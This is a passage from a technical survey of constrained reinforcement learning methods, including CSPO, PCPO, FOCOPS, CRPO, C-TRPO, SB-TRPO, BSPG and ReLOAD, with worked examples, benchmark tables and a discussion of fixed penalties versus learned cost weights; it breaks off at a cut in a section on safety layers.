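Belouadah and colleagues reran a dozen methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. On Hopper, PID and PPO-Lagrangian both stayed within the limit, with rewards of 1,579 and 607. On Car Goal, PID met the limit with a reward of only 6.2, while PPO-Lagrangian slightly exceeded it, with a reward of 27.7 and a cost of 26.8. The proportional term removes the oscillation in principle, but a controller tuned for one task can be far too conservative on another.

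### Correcting by the distance to the limit

CSPO, the method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, keeps the learned weight and adds a correction whenever the policy is over its limit. Let c(θ) be the predicted excess cost and b its gradient. To first order, the shortest step back to the limit is −c b/‖b‖², whose length is c/‖b‖. Where the cost changes steeply with the weights a short step is enough, and where it is flat the policy has to move further. CSPO builds this into the objective by subtracting

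(α/2) max{0, c(θ)}²/‖b‖²,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess to remove. The program computes ‖b‖ once per batch of episodes and then holds it fixed. Differentiating shows that the policy follows the reward gradient minus an effective weight times the cost gradient:

effective weight = λ + α max{0, c(θ)}/‖b‖².

CSPO is thus close to PID control with only a proportional term added. That term acts only when the cost is above the limit, and its gain, α/‖b‖², adjusts to the slope of the cost. CSPO can also react within a round, because the program re-evaluates c(θ) after every gradient step.

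The correction and its gradient vanish once the policy meets the limit, so the constrained problem keeps the same first-order optimal points. Belouadah and colleagues prove convergence to an approximate first-order optimal point in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε⁶ for accuracy ε. They assume smooth functions with bounded gradients, a capped λ and a policy that satisfies the limit with room to spare. A single step is guaranteed to reduce the excess only when it is above a threshold proportional to the size of the reward gradient divided by α. Below that threshold, further reduction depends on λ, which changes more slowly. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the threshold ten times higher, so the choice of α depends on the reward scale, a dependence that Stooke and colleagues had removed.

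On Point Button, CSPO earned a reward of 10.2 at a cost of 24.4, compared with 9.1 at 24.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 7.0 at 25.0 for CPO. On HalfCheetah it earned 2,008, well below PID's 2,798, although both met the cost limit. As intended, recovery was slower where the cost gradient was steep. The simulated humanoid took an average of 6.2 epochs to return below the limit from steep regions and 2.3 from flat ones.

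Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for the running robots and 0.3 for navigation. They also proposed setting α to the current excess divided by the limit, capped at 1, so that it doesn't have to be chosen by hand. This rule cannot work when the limit is zero. Like the rest of the method, it also relies on a cost gradient that is hard to estimate when costs are rare.

### Reward step first, projection second

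The trust-region repairs start from CPO's linearised problem. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the problem in two. Their method, PCPO, first takes the full TRPO step for reward and then moves to the nearest point that meets the linearised cost limit. In the notation used for CPO, with distance measured by H, the update is

Δ = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g − max{0, (√(2δ/q) r + c)/s} H⁻¹b.

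This formula always has a solution, so PCPO needs no separate recovery rule. In the two-weight example, when the policy exceeds its limit by 2, CPO's recovery step is (−1, 0), which halves the excess and lowers the predicted return by 1. PCPO's step is (−2, 0.71), which removes the predicted excess but lowers the predicted return by 1.29.

However, the PCPO step leaves the trust region. Its length is 2.1, while the region's radius is 1, and the linear prediction becomes less reliable as the step grows. For a policy within its limit, Yang and colleagues' bound on the worst-case violation is the same as CPO's. For a policy over the limit, the bound is larger because δ is replaced by δ + c²/(2s), which here is 2.5 instead of 0.5.

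PCPO can also be too cautious near the limit. At c = 0 it takes the step (0, 0.71), whereas CPO takes (0, 1). The projection removes part of the reward step, and PCPO does not extend what remains to the edge of the trust region. If the reward and cost gradients have a correlation of 0.95 in the H⁻¹ inner product, PCPO uses only 31 per cent of the trust region's radius. Such close alignment is likely when an agent has to approach danger to earn reward.

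Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two robot tasks from the CPO paper and two traffic-control tasks. They report about 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and 15 per cent more reward on average than earlier methods. PCPO did less well in the rerun by Belouadah and colleagues, where it earned a reward of 1,729 on the simulated ant, compared with 3,056 for CPO. Both methods stayed well below the cost limit. PCPO removes the infeasible subproblem, but its gains are smaller near the limit, and its steps are larger and less reliable far above it.

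### Solving for the policy before fitting the network

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, object to two approximations in CPO: the linearised problem and the conjugate-gradient solution. Their method, FOCOPS, first solves CPO's surrogate problem as if it could set every action probability freely. The solution is

π*(a|s) = πₖ(a|s) exp( (A(s, a) − λA_C(s, a))/κ ) / Z(s),

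where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one, and λ and κ are the multipliers of the cost limit and the trust region. (Zhang and colleagues write ν for the cost weight and λ for κ.) The program then trains the network to imitate π* by minimising the average KL divergence between the two. Ordinary gradient steps on the recorded episodes are enough for this, so FOCOPS never needs H.

In the two-action example, the formula multiplies the odds of playing risky by e^((2 − λ)/κ). With κ = 1 and λ = 1.79, p rises from 0.35 to the limit of 0.4. If λ is still 0, p rises to 0.80, twice the limit.

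The method therefore depends on having the right λ. Finding it exactly requires solving a dual problem that contains Z(s), which is impractical when there are many actions. Zhang and colleagues instead fix κ after a search over values and adjust λ with the ordinary primal-dual update. CPO's worst-case bound holds for π* if the multipliers are exact and the starting policy is within the limit, but it does not hold for the fitted network with approximate multipliers. To limit the error, the program drops from the gradient any state in which the new policy has moved too far from the old one.

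FOCOPS thus removes CPO's approximations but brings back the cost weight that reacts late. In the rerun by Belouadah and colleagues, FOCOPS had a reward of 20.8 and a cost of 31.0 on Car Goal, while CPO had a reward of 26.7 and a cost of 27.4. On HalfCheetah, however, FOCOPS had the highest reward, 2,871, of the methods that met the cost limit.

### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no cost weight. Before each update, the program estimates the current policy's costs. If every cost is at most its limit plus a tolerance η, the program stores the policy and takes a step that raises reward. Otherwise it picks one cost that is above this bound and takes a step that lowers it. Any policy-gradient method can supply the steps, and the first policy does not have to meet the limits.

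The switch is immediate, whereas a learned weight takes time to fall after the cost has dropped. But the program does not check whether a reward step will break the limit. In the two-action example, with steps of 0.1 and no tolerance, a policy that starts at p = 0.35 alternates between 0.35 and 0.45.

At the end, CRPO returns one of the stored policies at random. Each of them passed the test individually, so none can exceed a limit by more than the tolerance plus the estimation error. A Frank–Wolfe mixture has no such protection. For problems small enough for a table of states and actions, Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates both the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are at most of order

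√(number of state-action pairs)/((1 − γ)^1.5 √T),

provided that the program estimates action values accurately and sets η to the same order. With 100 state-action pairs and γ = 0.99, this is 10,000/√T before constants, so an error of 1 would take about 100 million updates. A similar theorem for wide two-layer networks adds an error that shrinks with the width. There the violation falls as 1/√T, compared with 1/T^(1/4) in the best earlier result for a primal-dual method.

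The experiments used two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two cost limits. Neither task is as hard as those in Safety Gym. Both CRPO and a tuned primal-dual method used TRPO steps. Over ten seeds, CRPO's costs dropped below the limits sooner and then stayed almost exactly at the limits, and its reward was higher. The paper reports these results as curves.

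Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a reward step can undo the previous cost step, and the reverse. Their remedy blends the two directions near the limit. Let g be the reward gradient and h the direction that lowers cost. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, the program removes from each the part that opposes the other, and then averages:

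½ [ g − (g·h/‖h‖²) h + h − (g·h/‖g‖²) g ].

Otherwise it averages g and h directly. In CPO's two-weight example, where g = (1, 1) and h = (−1, 0), the blended direction is (−0.25, 0.75). To first order, this direction both raises reward and lowers cost, while neither of CRPO's steps does both here. The designer has to choose how wide the blending zone is and can also change the weights of the average.

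Liu, Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, a two-page student abstract, raise the same objection and propose a check before each reward step. With M for the matrix of second derivatives of the cost, the program predicts that the step g will raise cost if

b·g + ½ gᵀMg > 0.

In that case it multiplies the step by the smaller of 1 and k = −2 b·g/(gᵀMg), which is meant to leave the cost unchanged.

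The rule works only when the reward gradient lowers cost at first and the curvature then raises it. If b·g and gᵀMg are both positive, k is negative and the policy moves against the reward gradient. If b·g is positive and gᵀMg is negative, the check triggers only when k is above 1, so the step goes ahead unchanged. In the two-action example, with a logistic policy at p = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the rule lowers p to about 0.009, although the cost was already far below the limit.

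In the one reported test, on Point Goal, CAPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 less often than CPO but earned less reward throughout. CPO stayed above the limit even after training had settled. CAPO's results are consistent with trading reward for lower cost, but they do not show that the check resolves the conflict. The abstract contains no comparison with CRPO.

### A barrier inside the trust region

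CPO's cost limit affects an update only when the proposed step would cross it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, change the trust region so that the limit has an effect earlier. Their method, C-TRPO, measures the size of an update by

D + β [ φ(m − u) − φ(m) + φ′(m) u ],

where m = d − C(πₖ) is the unused part of the cost limit, u is the predicted rise in cost and β is a positive constant. The function φ acts as a barrier: its slope becomes infinitely steep as its argument falls to zero. Milosevic and colleagues use φ(x) = x log x in their experiments. The update is then an ordinary TRPO step in which

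H + β φ″(m) bbᵀ

replaces H. For x log x, φ″(m) is 1/m, so movement that raises cost becomes more expensive as the margin shrinks. When β approaches zero, the update approaches CPO's.

If C-TRPO could solve its idealised problem exactly, no update from a safe policy would break the limit. The theorem about safety during training assumes infinitely small steps, exact gradients and a policy class that can represent every policy. In practice, the algorithm estimates u and m from samples and can leave the safe set. It then reduces only the cost until the cost is below 80 per cent of the limit. This margin keeps the policy from getting stuck at the limit, but it makes C-TRPO give up reward in cases where CPO could still meet the limit with an ordinary step.

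With φ(x) = x log x, the strength of the barrier term for a given β depends on the units of cost. Measuring cost in units a tenth the size multiplies b and m by 10, which makes the term ten times stronger. With φ(x) = −log x, the other function that Milosevic and colleagues consider, the term would not change.

They compared C-TRPO with nine methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. Unlike CPO, C-TRPO ended within the limit on average, and it had a lower total violation over training than the other high-return methods. They credit both the barrier and the extra recovery margin for these results. On seven tasks in the rerun by Belouadah and colleagues, C-TRPO always earned less than CPO, while its final cost was lower on four and higher on three. The barrier makes the approach to the limit more gradual, but it cannot correct a margin that the program has misestimated.

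### Limits of zero

When any cost is unacceptable, CPO's recovery step becomes the normal case. Once it has found a policy with almost no cost, usually one that hardly attempts the task, CPO rejects every update that would raise cost even temporarily. *SB-TRPO* replaces the demand to reach the limit with a demand for progress. The program computes two full trust-region steps, Δᵣ for the largest gain in reward and Δ_c for the largest cut in cost, and combines them:

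Δ = (1 − μ) Δᵣ + μ Δ_c.

SB-TRPO uses the smallest μ for which the predicted reduction in cost is at least a fraction β of the largest possible reduction. β, called the safety bias, is 0.75 in the main experiments. A step that meets this condition always exists, so SB-TRPO has no separate recovery phase.

Combining the two steps is simpler than solving for the best step, but it gives up reward. In the two-weight example, Δᵣ is (0.71, 0.71) and Δ_c is (−1, 0), so μ is 0.85 and the combined step is (−0.75, 0.10), which is predicted to change return by −0.65. The best step with the same cut in cost is (−0.75, 0.66), which changes return by only −0.09. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the method is guaranteed to lower cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero. It is guaranteed not to lower reward only if Δ_c itself does not lower reward, but in this example Δ_c does lower it.

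The table shows results on three of the hardest navigation tasks, with a cost limit of zero for every method. The safe share is the proportion of episodes with no cost. Safe reward is the average reward when the reward from any episode with a cost is counted as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO safe reward | Safe share | CPO safe reward | Safe share | PPO-Lagrangian safe reward | Safe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
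| Point Goal | 1.6 | 68% | −1.3 | 86% | 1.3 | 47% |
| Car Goal | 1.4 | 66% | −0.73 | 82% | 1.2 | 45% |
| Point Button | 0.9 | 47% | −2.4 | 76% | 0.58 | 18% |

SB-TRPO makes progress on three tasks where CPO loses reward, but CPO has more safe episodes on all three. Part of the difference may come from a separate design choice, the omission of critics from SB-TRPO. Adding them on Point Goal raised its reward from 2.4 to 5.0 and its cost from 18 to 25. Varying β between 0.6 and 0.9 traded reward against safety along an almost straight line.

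### Steering towards the limit from both sides

A policy can also lose return by keeping its cost below the limit. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy with the highest unconstrained return exceeds the cost limit d, every optimal policy within the limit has a cost of exactly d. If an optimal policy's cost were below d, mixing its occupancy measure with a little of an unconstrained optimum's would raise the return and still meet the limit.

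Their update, BSPG, follows

g − (g·b/‖b‖²) b − η c b/‖b‖.

The first two terms are the gradient projection that Uchibe and Doya used, applied at every update and not only at the limit. The last term lowers cost when the excess c is positive and raises it when c is negative. Collecting the terms in b gives a cost weight of

λ = g·b/‖b‖² + η c/‖b‖.

CPO's weight is (g·b + κc)/‖b‖² when H is the identity and both constraints bind. BSPG therefore has the same form, but it uses a fixed gain η instead of a multiplier computed from the trust region. To first order, a step with learning rate α removes a fraction αη‖b‖ of the excess, so the policy overshoots when αη‖b‖ is greater than 1.

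Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and further regularity conditions, the cost converges to the limit from either side at a rate of 1/√T. On one Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, BSPG earned more reward and stayed closer to the limit than the methods they compared it with.

The method relies on higher reward being available at the cost limit. In the two-action example with p as the only parameter, the projected reward gradient is zero and the last term alone drives p to 0.4. It would do this even if the risky action earned 0 instead of 3, although the best policy would then never take that action. A policy held exactly at the limit will also exceed it in many updates, because a noisy estimate of a cost near the limit is often on the wrong side of it.

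### The same update and the same tasks

The next table shows five of these rules applied to the two-weight example, before any line search. Each rule is applied to a policy 0.5 below its limit and to one 0.5 above. CRPO uses TRPO steps and a tolerance below 0.5, C-TRPO uses β = 1, and BSPG uses η = 1 and a learning rate of 1.

| Method | Step from 0.5 below | Predicted excess | Step from 0.5 above | Predicted excess |
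|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | (0.50, 0.87) | 0 | (−0.50, 0.87) | 0 |
| PCPO | (0.50, 0.71) | 0 | (−0.50, 0.71) | 0 |
| CRPO | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.21 | (−1, 0) | −0.50 |
| C-TRPO | (0.29, 0.87) | −0.21 | (−1, 0) | −0.50 |
| BSPG | (0.50, 1) | 0 | (−0.50, 1) | 0 |

CPO's step is the exact solution of the linearised problem, so no rule can achieve a higher predicted reward within the same trust region and predicted cost. (BSPG's step is longer than the trust region allows.) Any advantage over CPO must come from what the linear model leaves out, chiefly curvature and errors in the estimated costs and gradients. PCPO and FOCOPS do little about errors in the measured cost. C-TRPO's margin absorbs some of them, and a learned cost weight corrects persistent errors over time.

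Belouadah and colleagues' rerun gives final scores for seven methods on these two tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds.

| Method | Humanoid reward | Cost | Point Goal reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,213 | 18.3 | 22.6 | 26.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6,415 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| PID Lagrangian | 6,417 | 26.4 | 6.4 | 25.1 |
| CSPO | 6,497 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| PCPO | 4,706 | 14.7 | 19.8 | 27.1 |
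| FOCOPS | 5,296 | 26.7 | 15.6 | 30.8 |
| C-TRPO | 5,451 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 24.8 |

CSPO was the only repair that earned more reward than CPO while meeting the cost limit on either task. CSPO's designers ran this comparison and chose α separately for the two kinds of task, so it is weaker evidence about the other methods. FOCOPS, for example, did much better in the longer runs by Tomilin and colleagues.

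The repairs that most clearly remove a fault are the PCPO and SB-TRPO updates, which always have a solution, and the rescaling of gradients by Stooke and colleagues. The other repairs replace one setting with another, which is still worthwhile if the new setting needs less careful tuning. Xu and colleagues report that CRPO works over a wide range of tolerances, while the primal-dual baseline was very sensitive to the learning rate of its cost weight. Milosevic and colleagues found that values of β up to 1 did not reduce C-TRPO's return on most tasks, though larger values did. FOCOPS is the weakest case because it keeps the learning rate of the cost weight and adds κ.

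## What a cost weight cannot express or guarantee, from 2020

PID control and the other fixes for the cost weight try to bring it to the right value and keep it there. But a designer who knew that value in advance could train a policy with it and still end up far over the limit. In the two-action example, the right weight is 2, and at that weight always playing risky is as good as any other policy. The same difficulty arises in every finite problem whose best policy must randomise.

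### Why the right weight only produces a tie

With a fixed weight, a finite problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. Suppose that no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem. Let π* be the best policy within the limit and λ* the right weight. Since the duality gap is zero, the largest value of J(π) − λ*(C(π) − d) over all policies is J(π*). Both π* and some deterministic policy reach this value, so they tie under the weight λ*.

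1. Because π* meets the limit, its own value of J(π) − λ*(C(π) − d) is at least J(π*), and it cannot be larger. So π* maximises the weighted return, and either λ* is zero or C(π*) is exactly d.
2. The occupancy measure of π* is an average of the measures of some deterministic policies. The weighted return is linear in the measure, so these policies' weighted returns average to the maximum. None can exceed the maximum, so each of them attains it.
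3. If λ* were zero, all these deterministic policies would earn J(π*). At least one would meet the limit, because their average cost does, and it would solve the constrained problem. That contradicts the assumption, so λ* is positive and the costs average to exactly d.
4. If every cost were exactly d, the tie would make all the returns equal, and again a deterministic policy would solve the problem. So at least one of the tied policies breaks the limit, and at least one stays below it.

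Training with λ* therefore does not favor π* over a policy that breaks the limit. The weight also does not specify how often to take the risky action. In the two-action example, limits of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 per step require three different policies, but the right weight is 2 for all of them.

How much this matters depends on the problem. With one cost limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, so it lies between two deterministic policies that differ only there. If that state has little effect on reward and cost, either policy will be nearly right. The two-action example has only one state, and choosing the safe policy loses 0.8 of the 1.8 reward per step.

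### The reward hypothesis

In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls the belief that the right weight solves a constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". The post examines Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis appears limiting for problems with constraints on expected returns. The argument assumes finitely many states and actions and one discount factor for all rewards. It rules out only an equivalent unconstrained problem with the same states and actions, so adding information to the state might still produce one.

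A small example in the post shows that the best policy under a constraint can also depend on the mix of starting states, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal for every mix. An agent starts on the left or on the right and takes one step that counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 but adds −1 to a second total, which must not be negative on average. Starting on the right adds 1 to both totals. If 80 per cent of episodes start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 0.75. If 60 per cent do, it stays with probability 1/3. In both cases, staying and moving are equally good when the weight is 1. A policy trained on one mix of starting states can therefore break the limit on another.

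A designer might prefer a deterministic policy, since it is hard to explain to a customer why a coin toss decided what they saw, but Szepesvári shows that even checking whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard. The proof turns a directed graph into a decision problem in which the agent earns 1 each time it leaves a chosen node. With N nodes, a deterministic policy has a return of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it visits every node once before coming back. Finding such a route is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

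Szepesvári also argues that most learning algorithms update the weight too slowly relative to the policy. In Borkar's actor-critic and in RCPO, the weight changes slowest, so the policy has time to reach the best response to each weight, which is usually an extreme policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, only the variable with the slower updates converged. The policy kept swinging between its extremes when the weight was slower, but approached the optimum, with oscillations, when the policy was slower. The post leaves a general proof that the reversed speeds work as an open problem.

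### Putting the weight into the state

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Miguel Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy will keep switching and build the switching into the finished agent. Their example is a monitoring task with three rooms. From room 0 the agent must go to room 1 or room 2, where it can stay or return to room 0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of rooms 1 and 2, and as much of the remaining time as possible in room 0.

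Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each room. No pair of weights makes this policy the only optimal one. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in room 0. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in that room forever. If both equal 1, all three rooms give the same reward and every policy ties. An agent with a memory could solve the task without a coin by repeating the route 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2.

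The method uses the cost weight as that memory. During training, the program draws many weights and trains one policy π(a|s, λ) that takes the weight as an extra input. After training, the agent keeps applying the primal-dual update as it acts. Every T₀ steps, it compares the average cost of those steps with the per-step limit and changes λ with learning rate η, so it becomes more cautious when it has built up a large excess. In the two-action example, this produces the same five-round cycle as before, but the cycle is now the intended behavior.

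Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability 1. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds the difference between a single step's cost and the limit. With η = 0.5 and B = 0.6, the shortfall in the two-action example is at most 0.09 (the actual shortfall is zero). The theorem assumes that

- some policy meets every limit with room to spare,
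- the trained policy is optimal for every weight the agent meets,
- the average over T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost.

It does not promise that the policy at any particular moment is close to optimal.

A guarantee about long-run average cost also allows high costs early on. In the two-action example, an agent that starts with λ = 0 takes the risky action for the first seven rounds. Its average cost still tends to 0.4, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost is about 44, over the limit of 40.

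A policy trained for all weights in advance can respond at once when the weight changes. In the three-room task, an ordinary primal-dual method took about 8,000 more episodes to change its behaviour after a weight had passed 1, and the weight kept growing in the meantime. In a larger test, the agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the four requirements. However, the agent has to measure its costs for as long as it operates, and it may stay over a limit for long stretches before it compensates.

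Other methods add the accumulated cost, rather than the weight, to the state. In an episode of 100 steps with a budget of 40, a policy that receives this total as input can take the risky action exactly 40 times and get as much reward as the randomised policy without exceeding the budget in any episode. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) combines this with a reward penalty once the agent exceeds the limit. It also covers limits on the probability of a high cost and on the average cost of the worst episodes.

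The size of the penalty is a design choice. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues sets the reward to minus infinity after a violation, to rule out violations almost surely. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) instead uses the change in a potential function of the accumulated cost. This change is bounded at every step, and the changes over a run add up to the difference between the first and last potentials. The paper uses both properties to bound the total shortfall in reward and the total violation.

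### Violations that cancel out

The error cancellation that Sengupta and colleagues found in their warehouse mixture also affects the usual guarantees for primal-dual methods, which add up each round's excess over the limit. In the five-round cycle, the two risky rounds each exceed the limit by 0.6 and the three safe rounds are each 0.4 below it, so the total is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Counting only the violations gives a total of 1.2, or an average of 0.24 per round. That average stays the same however long training continues and whatever the weight's learning rate, because 40 per cent of the rounds are always risky.

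Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call these two totals weak and strong regret. After K episodes with policies π₁ to π_K they are

weak: Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d),

strong: Σₖ max{0, C(πₖ) − d}.

They define the same pair for lost reward. If strong regret is at most R, then at most R/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more.

Müller and colleagues give the first efficient primal-dual algorithm whose strong regret provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, in an unknown CMDP. It applies to tabular problems with fixed-length episodes. The regret bound is of order K^(13/14), so the bound on the average violation shrinks only as K^(−1/14), and halving it takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. The same group's earlier paper, *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, has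 a regret bound of order √K, which reduces this to four times as many episodes, but its algorithm needs much more computation per round.

The simulations are more encouraging than the theorem. Müller and colleagues generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and constraint conflicted. The ordinary primal-dual method never stopped breaking the limit. As in the two-action example, a higher learning rate made it oscillate faster but did not shrink the swings. The new algorithm's swings died out. The researchers tuned its settings by trial, because those from the theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit. The ordinary method looked better by weak regret, which lets errors cancel, so that measure can favour the less safe algorithm.

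### Entropy and the last iterate

The new algorithm breaks the tie with a bonus for randomness, like the one in SAC-Lagrangian. In the two-action example, when the bonus is weighted by a temperature of 0.1 and λ ≈ 2.04, the single best policy is to choose the risky action with probability 0.4. A learned cost weight can settle at this value of λ because the policy's cost then equals the limit.

Suppose the learner finds the best policy for each weight, the weight starts at 2.1 and η is 0.5. The weight then goes to 2.034, 2.042 and 2.040, and the last iterate plays risky with probability 0.4. Near the solution, each round multiplies the error in the weight by 1 − 2.4η, so the weight would oscillate again if η were above about 0.83. A lower temperature generally brings the policy closer to the solution of the original problem, but it also lowers this threshold.

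Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, prove convergence for a method of this kind in which the policy and the weight learn at the same speed. Their method also penalises large weights, through the update

λ ← max{0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(C(π) − d)},

where τ is the temperature (they also cap λ from above). This weight comes to rest when C(π) − d = τλ, so the policy ends slightly over the limit. If each episode of the two-action example lasted a single step and τ were 0.1, the policy would play risky with probability 0.60 instead of 0.4. With γ = 0.99 the excess is only about 0.2 on a limit of 40. Ding and colleagues show that a designer can remove it by tightening the limit in advance.

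For an error of at most ε in both reward and cost, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ iterations, which is a million at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. The proof covers only one limit. The same rate holds for policies built on linear features if the approximation error is of order ε⁸. Müller and colleagues extend the result to several limits, but this takes on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ iterations. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) is a more recent paper on the same problem.

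### Optimistic updates

Another remedy changes the gradient instead of the objective. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) replaces the latest gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one. This "optimistic" gradient is an estimate of the next one, based on the assumption that the latest change will repeat.

Suppose in the two-action example p changes by 0.1(2 − λ) per round and λ by 0.1(p − 0.4), both calculated from the previous round's values. With these ordinary gradients, each swing is about 17 per cent larger than the last, until p reaches 0 or 1. With optimistic gradients for both p and λ, each swing is about 15 per cent smaller than the last, so p settles at 0.4.

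If only the weight uses the optimistic gradient, the swings stay almost exactly the same size. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only one side optimistic is not enough in general. An optimistic weight is the same as PID control with equal proportional and integral gains and no derivative term. In the example, a larger proportional gain removes the oscillation, so the result is not an argument against PID control itself.

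With neural networks, ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous value network to calculate both gradients from the same data. Moskovitz and colleagues tested it with eight random seeds on simulated robots, using tasks and limits they chose because ordinary methods oscillated on them. In one task, a two-legged robot had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. With an ordinary method, the average over seeds looked stable, but in a single run the robot alternated between walking upright and lying on the ground. With ReLOAD, the robot learned to walk on its knees, which met both demands.

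In this set of tasks, ReLOAD ended with a higher score than the ordinary learned weight, PID control and a fixed weight. The fixed weight was the average of the weights the ordinary method had learned, so it should have been close to the right one. The tie argument predicts its failure, though an error in the estimated weight could also have contributed.

The theory behind ReLOAD is weaker than these results. The convergence proof covers only the version that optimises the occupancy measure directly, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such theory for the version that optimises a policy. Ding and colleagues prove fast convergence for an optimistic policy method, with a number of iterations that grows only as log²(1/ε). They assume that every state can be a starting state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often, and the constant in the rate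 depends on the problem. In their small test, this method hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward of the four methods compared. PID control was just as smooth but achieved much less reward.

### When a fixed penalty is enough

These difficulties don't matter if the designer has no particular limit in mind. A policy that is optimal for a positive weight λ is efficient, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much reward at a lower cost. If one did, it would have a higher weighted return, and the first policy would not be optimal. A designer who would accept any efficient policy can therefore train with a few fixed weights and pick the result that looks best.

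A fixed penalty is also the better choice when the weight is known. If the cost is electricity and the reward is revenue, the right weight is the price of electricity, and any limit on consumption would only reduce profit. A fixed weight can also meet some limits easily. With a limit of zero in the two-action example, every weight above 2 gives the best policy, because that policy is deterministic. But with a neural network, a very large weight can stop the agent from learning the task.

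In *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) accept penalties for preferences but argue that they are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. One of their arguments is that a penalty can miss the solution whatever its weight. For example, if the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. Minimising cos x + λ sin x instead gives π/2 for every λ below 1 and 0 for every λ above 1. At λ = 1 these two endpoints tie, so no λ gives π/6.

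This argument is weaker for a CMDP in which the learner can choose any policy. The best return is then a concave function of the cost limit, so the constrained optimum is always among the best policies for some cost weight. The argument applies in full when the network can represent only some policies, such as always safe and always risky.

Their second argument is that a weight is harder to choose than a limit. The designer can set a limit directly to the result they want, but must complete a full training run to see what result a weight gives. In a test that required half of a network's connections to be removed, finding a suitable weight took seven training runs. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one class. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values across six orders of magnitude, first as fixed weights and then as learning rates for a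 learned weight. None of the fixed weights came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the learning rates did. Among the fixed weights that met the requirement, the best gave an accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the learned weight. Learning the weight added about 5 per cent to the training time.

They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, so the test shows that the range of useful weights is narrow, not that no such weight exists. Similarly, in Tomilin and colleagues' robot experiments, a fixed weight that was safe on most of the easy tasks failed on most of the hard ones.

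Their third argument concerns accountability. Raising a limit from 25 to 30 openly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a weight from 1 to 0.8 can look like routine tuning. This holds for any algorithm, but it only supports stating and reporting a limit. A team that trains with a fixed penalty can do that too, by rejecting every policy whose measured cost exceeds the limit.

Ramirez and colleagues also discuss objections to their position. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the damping that prevents this adds settings to tune. They reply that these problems are reasons to improve the methods, because a penalty only moves the difficulty into the choice of weight. A policy may also meet a limit on the training data but break it on new data, though training with a penalty has the same problem.

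They also argue that a poor fixed weight changes the problem being solved, whereas a poor learning rate for the weight only makes the solution worse. In reinforcement learning the difference is smaller than this suggests. In the two-action example with exact responses, no learning rate makes the weight settle, and a designer who stops training at an arbitrary round gets either the always-safe or the always-risky policy, just as with a fixed weight. In Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example, the plain learned weight also did not converge, and they had to add a proportional term with a large enough gain.

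## Lost gradients behind safety layers and the Frank–Wolfe remedy, from 2021

A cost weight limits cost only on average, so a designer who needs every action to be allowed usually puts a safety layer behind the policy. But this layer can stop the policy from learning. If it turns many proposed actions into the same executed action, a small change in the proposal has no effect on the reward, and the policy gradient gives no direction for improvement. In *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named this the zero-gradient problem and proposed applying the Frank–Wolfe step to actions, one state at a time.

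### What the projection removes

Let u be the proposed action, P(u) the nearest allowed action, and Q(s, a) the critic's estimate of the value of executing a in state s. If the program differentiates through the layer, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the proposal as

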